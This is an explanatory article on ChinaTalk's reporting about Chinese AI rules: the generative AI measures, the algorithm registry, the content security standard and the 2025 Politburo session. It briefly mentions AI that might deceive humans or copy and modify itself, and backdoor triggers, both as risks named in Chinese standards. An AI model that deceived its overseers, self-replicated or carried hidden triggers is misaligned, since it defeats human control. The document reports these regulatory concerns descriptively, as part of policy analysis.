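# ChinaTalk's coverage of Chinese AI regulation and global AI governance initiatives

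## ChinaTalk and the first generative AI rules, 2022–2023

ChinaTalk is a newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jordan Schneider, previously worked at the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater. The podcast has run since 2017. As of 2026, ChinaTalk calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" and lists a team of five and past grants from funders including Coefficient Giving and the AI company Anthropic. In an earlier funding appeal, it put its readership at over 35,000.

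A typical piece mixes translation with commentary. Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's ChatGPT Fever*, combined passages from the Chinese press with Schneider's asides in square brackets, and the final section was for paying subscribers only. Other issues carry interviews, guest columns and work by anonymous contributors. The contributors do not all agree, so a judgement in ChinaTalk is the view of the individual contributor rather than a shared position.

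The regulator in most of these pieces is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which writes and enforces most of the country's AI rules. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University noted in *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, that the CAC has had primary authority over online content since 2014.

China's rules on generative AI were the third in a series. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023) traced the series back to 2017, when the Communist Party objected to ByteDance's news apps because algorithms rather than editors chose what people read. This led to a regulation on recommendation algorithms, issued on 31 December 2021, which also created the algorithm registry, a compulsory filing system for algorithms that can influence the public. Rules on "deep synthesis" followed on 25 November 2022. They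 targeted deepfakes and required labels on synthetic content that might mislead people. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and the CAC soon decided that rules written with fake video in mind were inadequate for chatbots. On 11 April 2023 the agency published a draft regulation on generative AI and asked for comments by 10 May.

### The draft of April 2023

Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, went through the draft on 14 April. Article 4(1), which had drawn the most attention, required anything a model generated to embody the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of virtues. It also banned subversion, separatism, obscenity, false information and anything that might disrupt the economic or social order. Zhang thought this differed little from ordinary internet censorship, and that the CAC would interpret the values according to the politics of the day, as it already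 did elsewhere.

The requirements about truth were newer. In the full translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, output "shall be true and accurate" (Article 4(4)), and providers must be able to ensure the veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data (Article 7(4)). A language model learns patterns from huge amounts of scraped text and has no built-in way to tell true sentences from false ones. Zhang called checking all that data a herculean task and added that ERNIE, the search company Baidu's chatbot, was already making things up. On Zhang's reading, no publicly available model could fully comply.

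Article 17 required providers to disclose the source, scale, type and quality of their training data, their rules for human labelling, and their basic algorithms. Zhang compared this with what Baidu had made public. A 2021 paper listed sources such as Wikipedia, Baidu's own search results and a knowledge graph of more than 50 million facts, and in March 2023 the chief executive, Robin Li, spoke of "trillions of web page data". That gives some idea of the data's size but not of its political content, bias or accuracy, which were the CAC's concerns. It was also more than American firms wanted to reveal at the time.

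Article 15 of the draft gave a provider three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, so that the content would not recur. Zhang called this a grace period and thought it might spare the authorities from shutting down too many products. That reading is a little generous, because in the translation by Huang and colleagues the retraining comes on top of "content filtering and other such measures", so a provider could not simply leave the fault in place for three months.

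The penalties were light. Under Article 20, existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information applied first to violations. Where those laws did not apply, the CAC could issue a warning. If the provider refused to correct the fault or the case was serious, the CAC could suspend the service and fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 RMB (about $1,460 to $14,600). Zhang pointed out that criminal prosecution was also possible.

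Technical limits were only one reason Zhang doubted that the CAC could enforce all this. Zhang argued that Chinese censorship works well overall, but that in its details it is "a reactive, manual, and sometimes haphazard machine". Censors had struggled with the volume of video during the "white paper" protests of November 2022, and a chatbot constantly produces new material. The draft partly relied on users to report bad output, but they might keep quiet for fear of losing a favourite chatbot, though competitors and journalists would be more willing to report it. Many Chinese lawyers also seemed unconvinced. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raised similar doubts, saying that keyword blocking would not work on generative models and that it was unclear whether the CAC had the technical skill to evaluate them.

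Yet Zhang also expected the rules to hold Chinese developers back. Even a rule that nobody can enforce can slow developers down through fear. If the red lines are vague and the regulator can choose when to act, a company has to be careful everywhere, including places the regulator would never have looked. Triolo likewise expected the rules to serve mainly as a deterrent at first.

Zhang credited this argument to "Jordan and Nicholas" in a previous ChinaTalk piece, meaning Jordan Schneider and probably Nicholas Welch, whom Language Log's *An assessment of AI in China* names as the author of a ChinaTalk article from May 2024. The piece is very probably an essay published in Foreign Policy on 3 March 2023, or a version of it. Zhang's article repeats word for word three sentences from the essay's opening, which CNAS reposted as *China’s Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023). According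 to these sentences, China's AI ambitions are heading for a "head-on collision" with its censorship regime because the party puts control of information above innovation, which "may dramatically hinder" the development of language models and leave China "a pace behind the West". Schneider had made much the same argument in a thread on 24 February.

The forecast was common at the time. Fortune (2023) found it hard to see how the draft would not seriously hold back firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing for DigiChina, gave the most concrete mechanism. She argued that the supply of training data already limited the size and capability of models, so companies that had to vouch for every source would struggle to match the datasets of their foreign rivals. Toner allowed that the clause might instead push Chinese teams to build better filters, but thought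 this less likely. Creemers expected the draft to redirect development more than slow it, with models going into cars and household appliances, where users don't ask for political opinions.

ChinaTalk had also published a partly opposing argument. In *ChatXiPT, Tweets of the Week, Three Body Problem, Trudeau Troubles* (Schneider and Mittelsteadt, 2023), the guest columnist Matthew Mittelsteadt agreed that engineering effort spent on propaganda takes away from making a product useful. But he argued that people abandon a chatbot that recommends Mao when they ask about cheese, so a government that wants people to use its country's chatbots has a reason to limit how much political content it puts into them.

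### What the final text changed

The CAC did soften the rules. The final version, the Interim Measures, is dated 10 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Many article numbers changed between the two versions, so those cited in commentary from that spring may not match the final text.

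| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public only, with an express exemption for other uses |
| Values | Art. 4(1): output must reflect the Core Socialist Values | Art. 4(1): providers and users must uphold them |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4(4): must be true and accurate | Art. 4(5): effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
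| Training data | Art. 7(4): ensure veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7(4): effective measures to increase them |
| Security assessment | Art. 6: before any service to the public | Art. 17: only for services able to sway or mobilise the public |
| Correcting a model | Art. 15: retraining within three months | Art. 14: prompt action, retraining and a report to the authorities, with no fixed period |
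| Information on data | Art. 17: information that could affect users' trust or choices, as regulators require | Art. 19: explanations to inspectors, who must keep them confidential |
| Penalties | Art. 20: fines of 10,000 to 100,000 RMB where other laws are silent | Art. 21: no fines of its own; warnings and suspension remain |

The exemption in Article 2 matters most. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, from August 2023, gave medical diagnosis and industrial automation as examples of exempt uses. It is less certain how far the exemption reversed the draft. The English translation of the draft seems to cover research even when it isn't tied to a public service, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only those who develop or use such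 products to serve the public. Toner had noticed the puzzle in April, because every later article of the draft applied only to providers. The exemption may therefore have clarified the scope of the rules as much as it narrowed it.

The exemption also doesn't help a company like Baidu much. Article 7 covers pre-training done by providers of public services, so a firm that means to launch a chatbot has to think about its data from the start. A change in wording did help such firms. They no longer have to ensure that their data are true, only to take measures to make them truer. Yirong Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, described this as a move from a duty about outcomes to a duty about conduct. A company could never have shown that billions of scraped sentences were all accurate, but it can show that it took measures.

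Sun and Zeng also counted the removal of the three-month deadline as a relaxation. This is only partly right, because Article 14 still requires retraining and adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. The CAC kept its political restrictions in full and expanded the list of banned content, which now includes harm to "the nation's image".

To explain why the CAC gave way, Sun and Zeng pointed to comments from Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and other companies, along with legal experts and state-affiliated research institutes. Six other agencies co-signed the final text, including the ministries for science and industry, whose job is to promote the technology. MERICS also cited geopolitics, noting that American export controls had complicated access to advanced chips since October 2022 and that the CAC had rarely had to regulate a field in which China was racing a rival. It concluded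 that the rules looked unlikely to kill innovation.

Enforcement also seems to have been light at first. In *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, Nathan Labenz introduced an interview with an anonymous ChinaTalk contributor by describing the rules as onerous on paper but so far only loosely enforced.

### The Hugging Face block

That contributor, who writes as "L-Squared", had reported a harsher episode in October 2023. L-Squared found in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that people in China could no longer reach Hugging Face without a virtual private network (VPN), which gets round the national firewall. Hugging Face is a New York company whose site lets developers share AI models and datasets, and by then it hosted hundreds of thousands of models.

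Hugging Face confirmed the problem two days after the story appeared. A spokesperson told Louise Matsakis of the news site Semafor that there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now" (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, 2023). The statement establishes that access was poor and that the company blamed the state, but not which agency acted or when.

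The evidence on timing comes from users. On 8 May 2023 someone on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, reported being unable to open Hugging Face, and Matsakis found complaints on the company's own forum from the same month. Service returned shortly after the May report. ChinaTalk's date for the later, longer outage, "at least September 12", seems to rest on a Beijing engineer with the username Johnson7788, who posted near-daily updates on Zhihu from 12 September to 8 October. The date may therefore mark when the engineer's log began rather than when the block did. Semafor repeated ChinaTalk's date and said the true start was unclear. The claim that the CAC was responsible also comes from Johnson7788, who reached that conclusion on 19 September after writing to Hugging Face and running network tests. The engineer then called and emailed several government offices, and each passed the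 matter on.

L-Squared thought the Interim Measures were a likely reason, because Hugging Face offered code and demonstrations of models that did not comply with them. The September outage fits this explanation, since it came four weeks after the rules took effect, but the May outage came before they were final. L-Squared suggested that the authorities might also want to push developers towards Chinese platforms. Those platforms had much less content at the time. A search for Llama, Meta's widely used open model, returned about 200 results on the Chinese site Gitee and over 9,000 on Hugging Face. Alibaba and Baidu ran their own model hubs, but companies were reluctant to contribute to a competitor's hub.

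Most researchers at companies and universities had legal VPNs and could keep working. The block did more harm to beginners and independent programmers, and a recent case in which a programmer forfeited three years' salary for using a VPN probably discouraged them from using one. L-Squared took the block as proof that the authorities were choosing control of information over a flourishing AI industry.

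### Did censorship slow Chinese AI?

The next test of the forecast in ChinaTalk was more favourable to the censors. In early 2024 Nancy Yu put political questions to four Chinese models: Alibaba's Qianwen, Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi. For three of them, she compared the version on the company's Chinese platform, where stricter controls applied, with the version on Hugging Face, which was still blocked in China but used by Chinese labs. The controls did make some answers worse. When asked on its Chinese platform whether China has the rule of law, Qianwen followed the official line but lapsed into phrases such as "the rule of Frosty". On questions that did not trigger censorship, the best Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT, and Yu concluded that China had struck "a functional balance" between control and quality. The test used only a handful of questions, and some models changed their answers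 when Yu asked again.

The older view persisted in July 2024, when Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* still cited China as the example of a stifling regime. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed comparably to leading American ones, and opinion changed quickly. By the second half of 2025, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, three Chinese labs were consistently among the ten most used on the model marketplace OpenRouter.

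The censorship had remained in place in the meantime. ChinaFile reported that University of Southern California researchers gave R1 more than 600 politically sensitive questions. In that test, R1 refused outright to answer fewer than 2 percent of them, but over 11 percent of its answers did not match the question or the model's own reasoning. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that the authorities had removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in a recent three-month period.

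In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

A three-month lag fits the March 2023 essay's phrase "a pace behind the West", but so would almost any gap, because the essay gave neither a size nor a date for the lag. The essay also warned of a dramatic hindrance, which has not happened, partly because the CAC retreated. Zhang and Toner were judging a draft whose strictest clauses never came into force, and Toner's mechanism in particular depended on the duty to guarantee training data. The March essay's broader argument was about censorship itself, which stayed, so it has held up less well than theirs.

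Raschka's three-month gap can't be used to measure the effect of censorship, because American chip controls have also been holding Chinese labs back since October 2022. The size of the controls' effect is itself uncertain. In November 2026 Schneider covered a new US export rule in a podcast episode. The rule was meant to close a loophole that let Chinese firms rent computing power in the cloud, which ChinaTalk estimated supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute. Without censorship, the gap might be three months, one month or nothing. Yu's comparison comes closer to separating the two causes, because both versions of the model came from the same lab with the same access to chips. But it measured the quality of answers to political questions, while the forecast was about how fast the labs would advance.

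## How the algorithm registry works in practice, 2024–2026

Besides the security assessment, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires companies to file their algorithms with the CAC. Specialists disagreed about whether this filing is simple registration, from which the government learns little more than which services exist, or in effect a licence, which lets the government decide which services may launch.

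In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a legal scholar not to be confused with the ChinaTalk writer Irene Zhang, cited lawyers who had observed that many AI firms were "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. That fits her broader argument that China's AI rules do more to help the industry than to protect the public. Sheehan (2024) argued almost the opposite in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, writing that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

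In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise tried to find out how the CAC handles filings in practice. (SB 1047 was a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models.) Bit Wise read official documents and Chinese legal commentary, and between April and June 2024 interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. The lawyers described two parallel procedures.

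The older procedure is the algorithm filing. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company has ten working days after launching a service to file, so the filing can hardly be a permission to launch. On paper the Interim Measures only extend this procedure to generative AI, but in practice the CAC added a second one, the large-model filing, in which the authorities test the model before the public can use it. The CAC doesn't use that name, and the only official sign of a second procedure is that the CAC publishes its results separately from the ordinary registry. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

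Angela Zhang's description therefore fits the algorithm filing, and Sheehan's fits the large-model filing. The large-model filing determines whether a public chatbot can launch, so Sheehan's description was more accurate for the services that the Interim Measures were written for. Bit Wise relied on only a few lawyers, who contradicted each other on details, and Sheehan had commented on a draft of the piece. But Bit Wise's sources agreed that the authorities test models before launch, and a later Bit Wise piece calls the approval a license.

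### One chatbot's path through both filings

A company that wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public starts with the algorithm filing, an online form that requires the type of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. According to the user manual studied in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), companies must also name each training dataset and its source, and state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information. The public sees much less. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, describes an algorithm that adds up three kinds of popularity and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient", which an outsider could have guessed. The filing did not appear to give officials access to the code.

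A company may have to file the same model twice. Baidu filed ERNIE once as a consumer app and website, and again as a technology it supplies to business customers. Bit Wise's sources considered this stage fairly easy and largely a formality, and many products need nothing more.

Because the chatbot is open to the public, the company also has to go through the large-model filing. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It then creates test accounts so that the provincial branch of the CAC can try out the model. There is no official information on what the testers ask, but every insider Bit Wise talked to expected content security to come first. If the CAC doesn't like the answers, the company fine-tunes the model by training it further on selected examples, and the branch resumes testing,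 which can take several rounds. Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial branch announces the filing and the service can launch.

The process typically takes two to five months, according to *China’s AI Landscape*, a later ChinaTalk article by Zilan Qian based on the registry's records. In February 2026, Beijing city officials said one-on-one guidance for companies had cut the average there to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

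Several parts of this account remain uncertain. Some of Bit Wise's sources said companies start the large-model filing themselves, while others said it always begins with a request from the CAC. Some said provincial branches run their own tests, while others said they only forward the documents to the central office. Bit Wise thought both might be true in different provinces. Some lawyers had also heard that the CAC hands the testing to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The scope is also unclear, because officials seem to interpret "public-facing" broadly and may include some products meant only for businesses.

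### Approvals and the lighter route

By August 2024 the CAC had approved 190 models. It publishes no list of failures, and one lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, possibly for a long time. The pass rate is therefore unknown. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. The CAC had not necessarily rejected the rest, since academic institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to put them online.

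The CAC struggled to keep up with the applications. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was considering sorting models by risk, so that only the riskier ones would face the full procedure. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and lower companies' costs.

A lighter route did appear, though it sorts services differently. If an app only calls a model that has already completed the filing, its operator registers it with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed the full filing by the end of 2025 and 435 apps had used the lighter registration. Of those apps, 330 registered during 2025, so the lighter route must have opened earlier. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026),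 a notice of 20 November, gives the latest totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by the end of October 2026.

In September and October 2026, the CAC added 133 filings, while local branches added 224 registrations. Simple registration with a local office, which Angela Zhang described, is now more common than filing. But each registered app depends on a model that has gone through the stricter filing procedure, so the government still controls the underlying models.

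Supervision continues after approval. Bit Wise heard that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with online platforms, and the November notice requires operators to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The CAC also goes after products already on the market. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly AI bulletin, reports more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products from the first stage of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the filed services and registered apps combined, so most of those products can't have been on the CAC's list.

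### The content security standard

A second piece by Bit Wise, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, explained how developers prepare the documents for the large-model filing. The guidance at the time was a May 2024 draft national standard, which largely repeated a technical document from that February. The standard is only "recommended" and has no legal force, but Bit Wise thought it might become binding in practice. This now seems likely, since the introduction to the final version lists filing and registration among the tasks it supports.

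CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published English translations of all three texts. Their titles contain the word anquan, which can mean "safety" or "security". The Chinese drafters chose "security" for their own English title. CSET prefers "safety" because it considers the text to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems and less about deliberate abuse.

Most of what the standard covers under this word is content. Its appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

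- eight kinds of content that violate the Core Socialist Values, such as subversion and separatism
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- two risks, inaccuracy and unreliability, that apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance

The first two groups get the most attention. Developers need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups need no keywords. Developers also need classifiers, models that sort text into categories, for all 31 risks. They use both tools to filter training data, monitor what users type and check what the model produces. If more than 5 percent of a sample from a data source is "illegal and unhealthy", they must not use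 that source.

Three banks of test questions come next. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, all about the first two groups of risks. The third has at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and "heroic martyrs". Without the third bank, a developer could pass the refusal test with a model that refused everything.

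Under the final standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. A tester checks this by hand, using at least 1,000 questions drawn from the large bank. A second check, in which software judges the answers, must also reach 90 percent.

This is more lenient on politics than it looks. The large bank needs only 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 out of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 200 of them, and a model could get half of those wrong and still pass if it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is much stricter, allowing the model to answer no more than 15 of 300 questions it should refuse. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than the test allows.

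Developers run these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said that almost nobody did. The question tests do not require anyone to probe the model adversarially. Several lawyers thought the rules on tracing training data were hard to enforce, and Bit Wise cited L-Squared's argument that companies could use non-compliant data and hide it from regulators.

Still, Bit Wise did not consider enforcement lax. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, reported that provincial branches of the CAC often demanded higher scores than the standard requires. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, or at most nine wrong answers out of 300. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend caution. But the authorities also run their own tests, and developers who pass only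 the self-administered ones don't get approval.

### From the draft to the final standard

The final standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The table compares it with CSET's 2024 translations of the two earlier versions, the technical document (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*) and the draft (*Cybersecurity Technology*).

| Subject | Technical document, February 2024 | Draft, May 2024 | Final, in force November 2025 |
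|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme frontier risks | One sentence of warning | None | None in the main text |
| Building on another company's model | Only if that model has completed the filing | No such rule | No such rule in the main text |
| Supply of chips and software | Developers must assess its security | Same | No such rule in the main text |
| 90 percent pass mark | A requirement | In an appendix "for reference" | In the main text |
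| Backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | Not mentioned | Monitor input for backdoor attacks | Inspect the model itself regularly |
| Models running on users' devices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Separate rules on filters, logs and updates |

Bit Wise pointed out the removal of the warning about frontier risks. The February document had told developers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for uses such as writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise took the focus on political content as evidence that Chinese regulators cared about it most. The deletion changed little in practice, because the February document had set no test for whether developers followed the warning.

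The rule about other companies' models had caused more confusion. Some read it as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough. Deleting the rule removed the apparent ban, but a service built on Llama still has to pass the same tests as any other.

The standard lists Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek among its drafting organisations. An Alibaba article in April 2024 had called for regulators to relax the controls on training data and rely more on controlling output, but the final standard still requires developers to filter all training data and keeps the 5 percent limit. More than half of its pages now describe how to check each requirement and what result to expect. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and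 update their models so quickly.

### What 6,000 filings reveal about the industry

The filings are compulsory and partly public, so they also work as a census of Chinese AI services. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from both procedures, up to November 2025, and concluded that Chinese AI was "a free-for-all, not a central plan".

Private companies have dominated model development and deployment since 2023. State-owned companies, universities and government bodies have become more active, but mostly with specialised tools. For example, Tongji University built CivilGPT for civil engineering, and state-controlled banks filed seven customer service assistants. Unlike DeepSeek, most leading private developers were building products for shopping, entertainment or office work rather than concentrating on a general-purpose text model.

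An earlier count had a similar result. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, from which Qian took part of the data, found 3,739 registered tools in April 2025 and linked about 22 percent of them to the state. The 22 percent is a broad measure of state involvement because it includes companies in which a state fund holds only a small stake.

The filings are also concentrated in a few places. In Qian's data, Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for over 80 percent of all models built or deployed. These places have the most talent and money, and their local governments also pay companies to file, which requires passing a test run by another part of the state. Dozens of cities in the five regions offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million RMB (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million RMB between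 2023 and 2025.

These rewards make the numbers harder to interpret. Local governments cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* advertised more than 200, or 30 percent of the national total. Qian warned that some filings may exist mainly because a city was paying for them. The count is also a poor guide to quality. In Trivium's data, for example, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three.

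According to Qian, the registry doesn't cover systems that companies use internally, military research, or operations abroad, and it records families of models instead of individual versions. DeepSeek's R1, for example, shares one "DeepSeek" entry with the company's other models.

The missing versions also matter for the licence question. Under the standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but the public records don't show whether the CAC tests the new version before launch. If it doesn't, a company with one approved model can release much more capable successors without the same examination.

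The gaps in the data skew the evidence about the central plan in both directions. The records understate how much the leading private developers are doing because updates go unrecorded, and they probably understate the role of the state because military and internal systems are missing. A registry of public chatbots and image generators would show private companies in the lead even if the government were directing a large programme elsewhere.

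Local competition is also compatible with central direction. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's call for subsidy applications, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), opens by citing the national "AI+" strategy as its purpose and offers vouchers for computing power, model use and training data. Trivium noted that Premier Li Qiang urged central state-owned companies in February 2025 to spend more on AI, and that several responded. Qian called the system a hybrid of planning and markets, which fits this evidence better than the article's title does. The filings make it unlikely that Beijing decides which company builds which model, but it could still set the goals and leave cities and companies to compete over them.

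## What the Politburo said about AI in April 2025

China's leaders set out their goals for AI partly through study sessions. At these meetings the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, hears a lecture on one topic, and General Secretary Xi Jinping then gives his views. The session of 25 April 2025 was about AI. Neither the lecture nor Xi's speech is public, so outsiders have only the readout, the official summary from the state news agency Xinhua.

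An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk went through this readout phrase by phrase in *Xi Takes an AI Masterclass* (2025). An audiobook listing dates the essay to 13 May, but the text mentions "last week's study session", so the contributor probably wrote it around the start of May.

Hu Jintao introduced the sessions after becoming General Secretary in 2002. According to the essay, party officials choose an expert and work with them on the lecture until it fits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The author therefore saw a session as a way to formalize and broadcast views Xi already holds, and rarely as the start of a new policy. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), described similar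 uses in 2007, including sending signals to lower officials and building consensus among the leaders.

There are exceptions. The author pointed out that a July 2023 session on military governance came a few months before nine generals were removed, and that the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session in its 2021 guidance on blockchain.

Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reported that leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions from the AI session. Zhejiang's party secretary promised a new computing power system and faster adoption of AI, which suggests he took the session mainly as a call for development.

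### The readouts of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo had held only one earlier study session on AI, on 31 October 2018. The author thought DeepSeek's success was the obvious reason for another. If preparations began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, three months of work would end in late April.

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout with CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

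| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Headline | "Healthy development" of AI | Self-reliance, applications and "orderly development" |
| Core technology | Must be "firmly grasped in our own hands" | The same aim, with high-end chips and foundational software named |
| Risks | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
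| Safeguards | Risk analysis, laws and ethics | Laws and ethics, plus monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Other countries | Competition in science and technology | AI as an "international public good", with help for the Global South |

The essay's summary of the economic part is mostly accurate. It translates one slogan as "self-strengthening" where CSET uses "self-reliant", but the Chinese phrase (自立自强) contains both ideas. In DigiChina's forum on the session, *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo called the passage on chips and software a direct response to American technology controls. The controls may explain why Xi named chips, but the 2018 readout already included the same aim, four years before the October 2022 chip controls.

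The author was also right that applications had become more prominent. In 2018 Xi spoke of a path "guided by demand" and discussed uses in industry, schools, hospitals and elder care, but only well into the text. In 2025 applications appear in the title and first paragraph. The author took this to imply more interest in spreading existing technology than in inventing new technology. CSET's translation only partly supports that, because the passage on winning "superiority" in AI starts with breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools.

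### The language on risk

The author found that the remarks on safety went further than those of 2018, and possibly further than anything Xi had said before. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, agreed in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the government had never before spoken of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. But the essay omits the first half of the sentence, where Xi says, in CSET's translation, that AI brings an "unprecedented opportunity for development".

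Xi then called for systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The author thought this closely resembled a document that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, had circulated at the Paris AI summit that February. One of the association's more ambitious priorities was to set warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The author concluded from this resemblance that the thinking of safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao was "clearly" resonating with the party's top leaders.

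"Clearly" is too strong, because Xi's phrase could have come from ordinary emergency planning. In DigiChina's forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and in the February 2025 revision of its National Emergency Response Plan. They also noted that Xi named no specific risk or technology, and thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered extreme risks.

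The English translations can also make the change since 2018 look larger than it was. DigiChina translated the standard phrase about control in 2018 as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while CSET's 2025 version has "safety, reliability, and controllability". "Secure" and "safety" both translate the same Chinese word, anquan, so a reader comparing the two versions might see a shift from security to safety that Xi never made.

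### An international public good

The 2025 readout ends with a paragraph on international cooperation, a subject that had no passage in the 2018 readout. The paragraph opens with the statement that AI can be an "international public good" that enriches all of humanity.

Foreign specialists had already encountered language similar to Xi's. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured at three study sessions, was the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", and Chinese and foreign experts later used the phrase in a statement in Venice in 2024. In DigiChina's forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment interpreted Xi's wording as borrowed directly from such statements and saw it as a possible, if narrow, basis for shared norms.

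The ChinaTalk author thought the influence was plausible but that Xi meant something different. The Venice idea is that preventing an AI disaster benefits everyone because the harm would cross borders, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of having AI. The rest of the paragraph supports this reading, since it turns next to helping the Global South build its technological capabilities and mentions rules and standards only at the end. The author suspected that even the common rules were mainly meant to ease the spread of Chinese AI and prevent a backlash against it.

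The author also argued from Xi's use of "international" (国际) rather than "global" (全球), although Xinhua's English report used "global". The author took "global" to mean the world as a single whole and "international" to mean dealings between countries, which may favour some partners over others. The "cynical read" was that Xi was offering a good deal to countries that work with China on AI, for example by letting developers in Indonesia download and build on DeepSeek's R1.

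This second argument is much weaker, because Xi's sentence refers to all humanity, which doesn't sound like an offer to selected partners. Singer and another forum contributor, Kristy Loke, both quoted the phrase as "global public good", so part of their disagreement with ChinaTalk may come from the translation. But even without the distinction, the surrounding sentences are enough to support reading it as an offer of technology.

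### What the lecturers reveal

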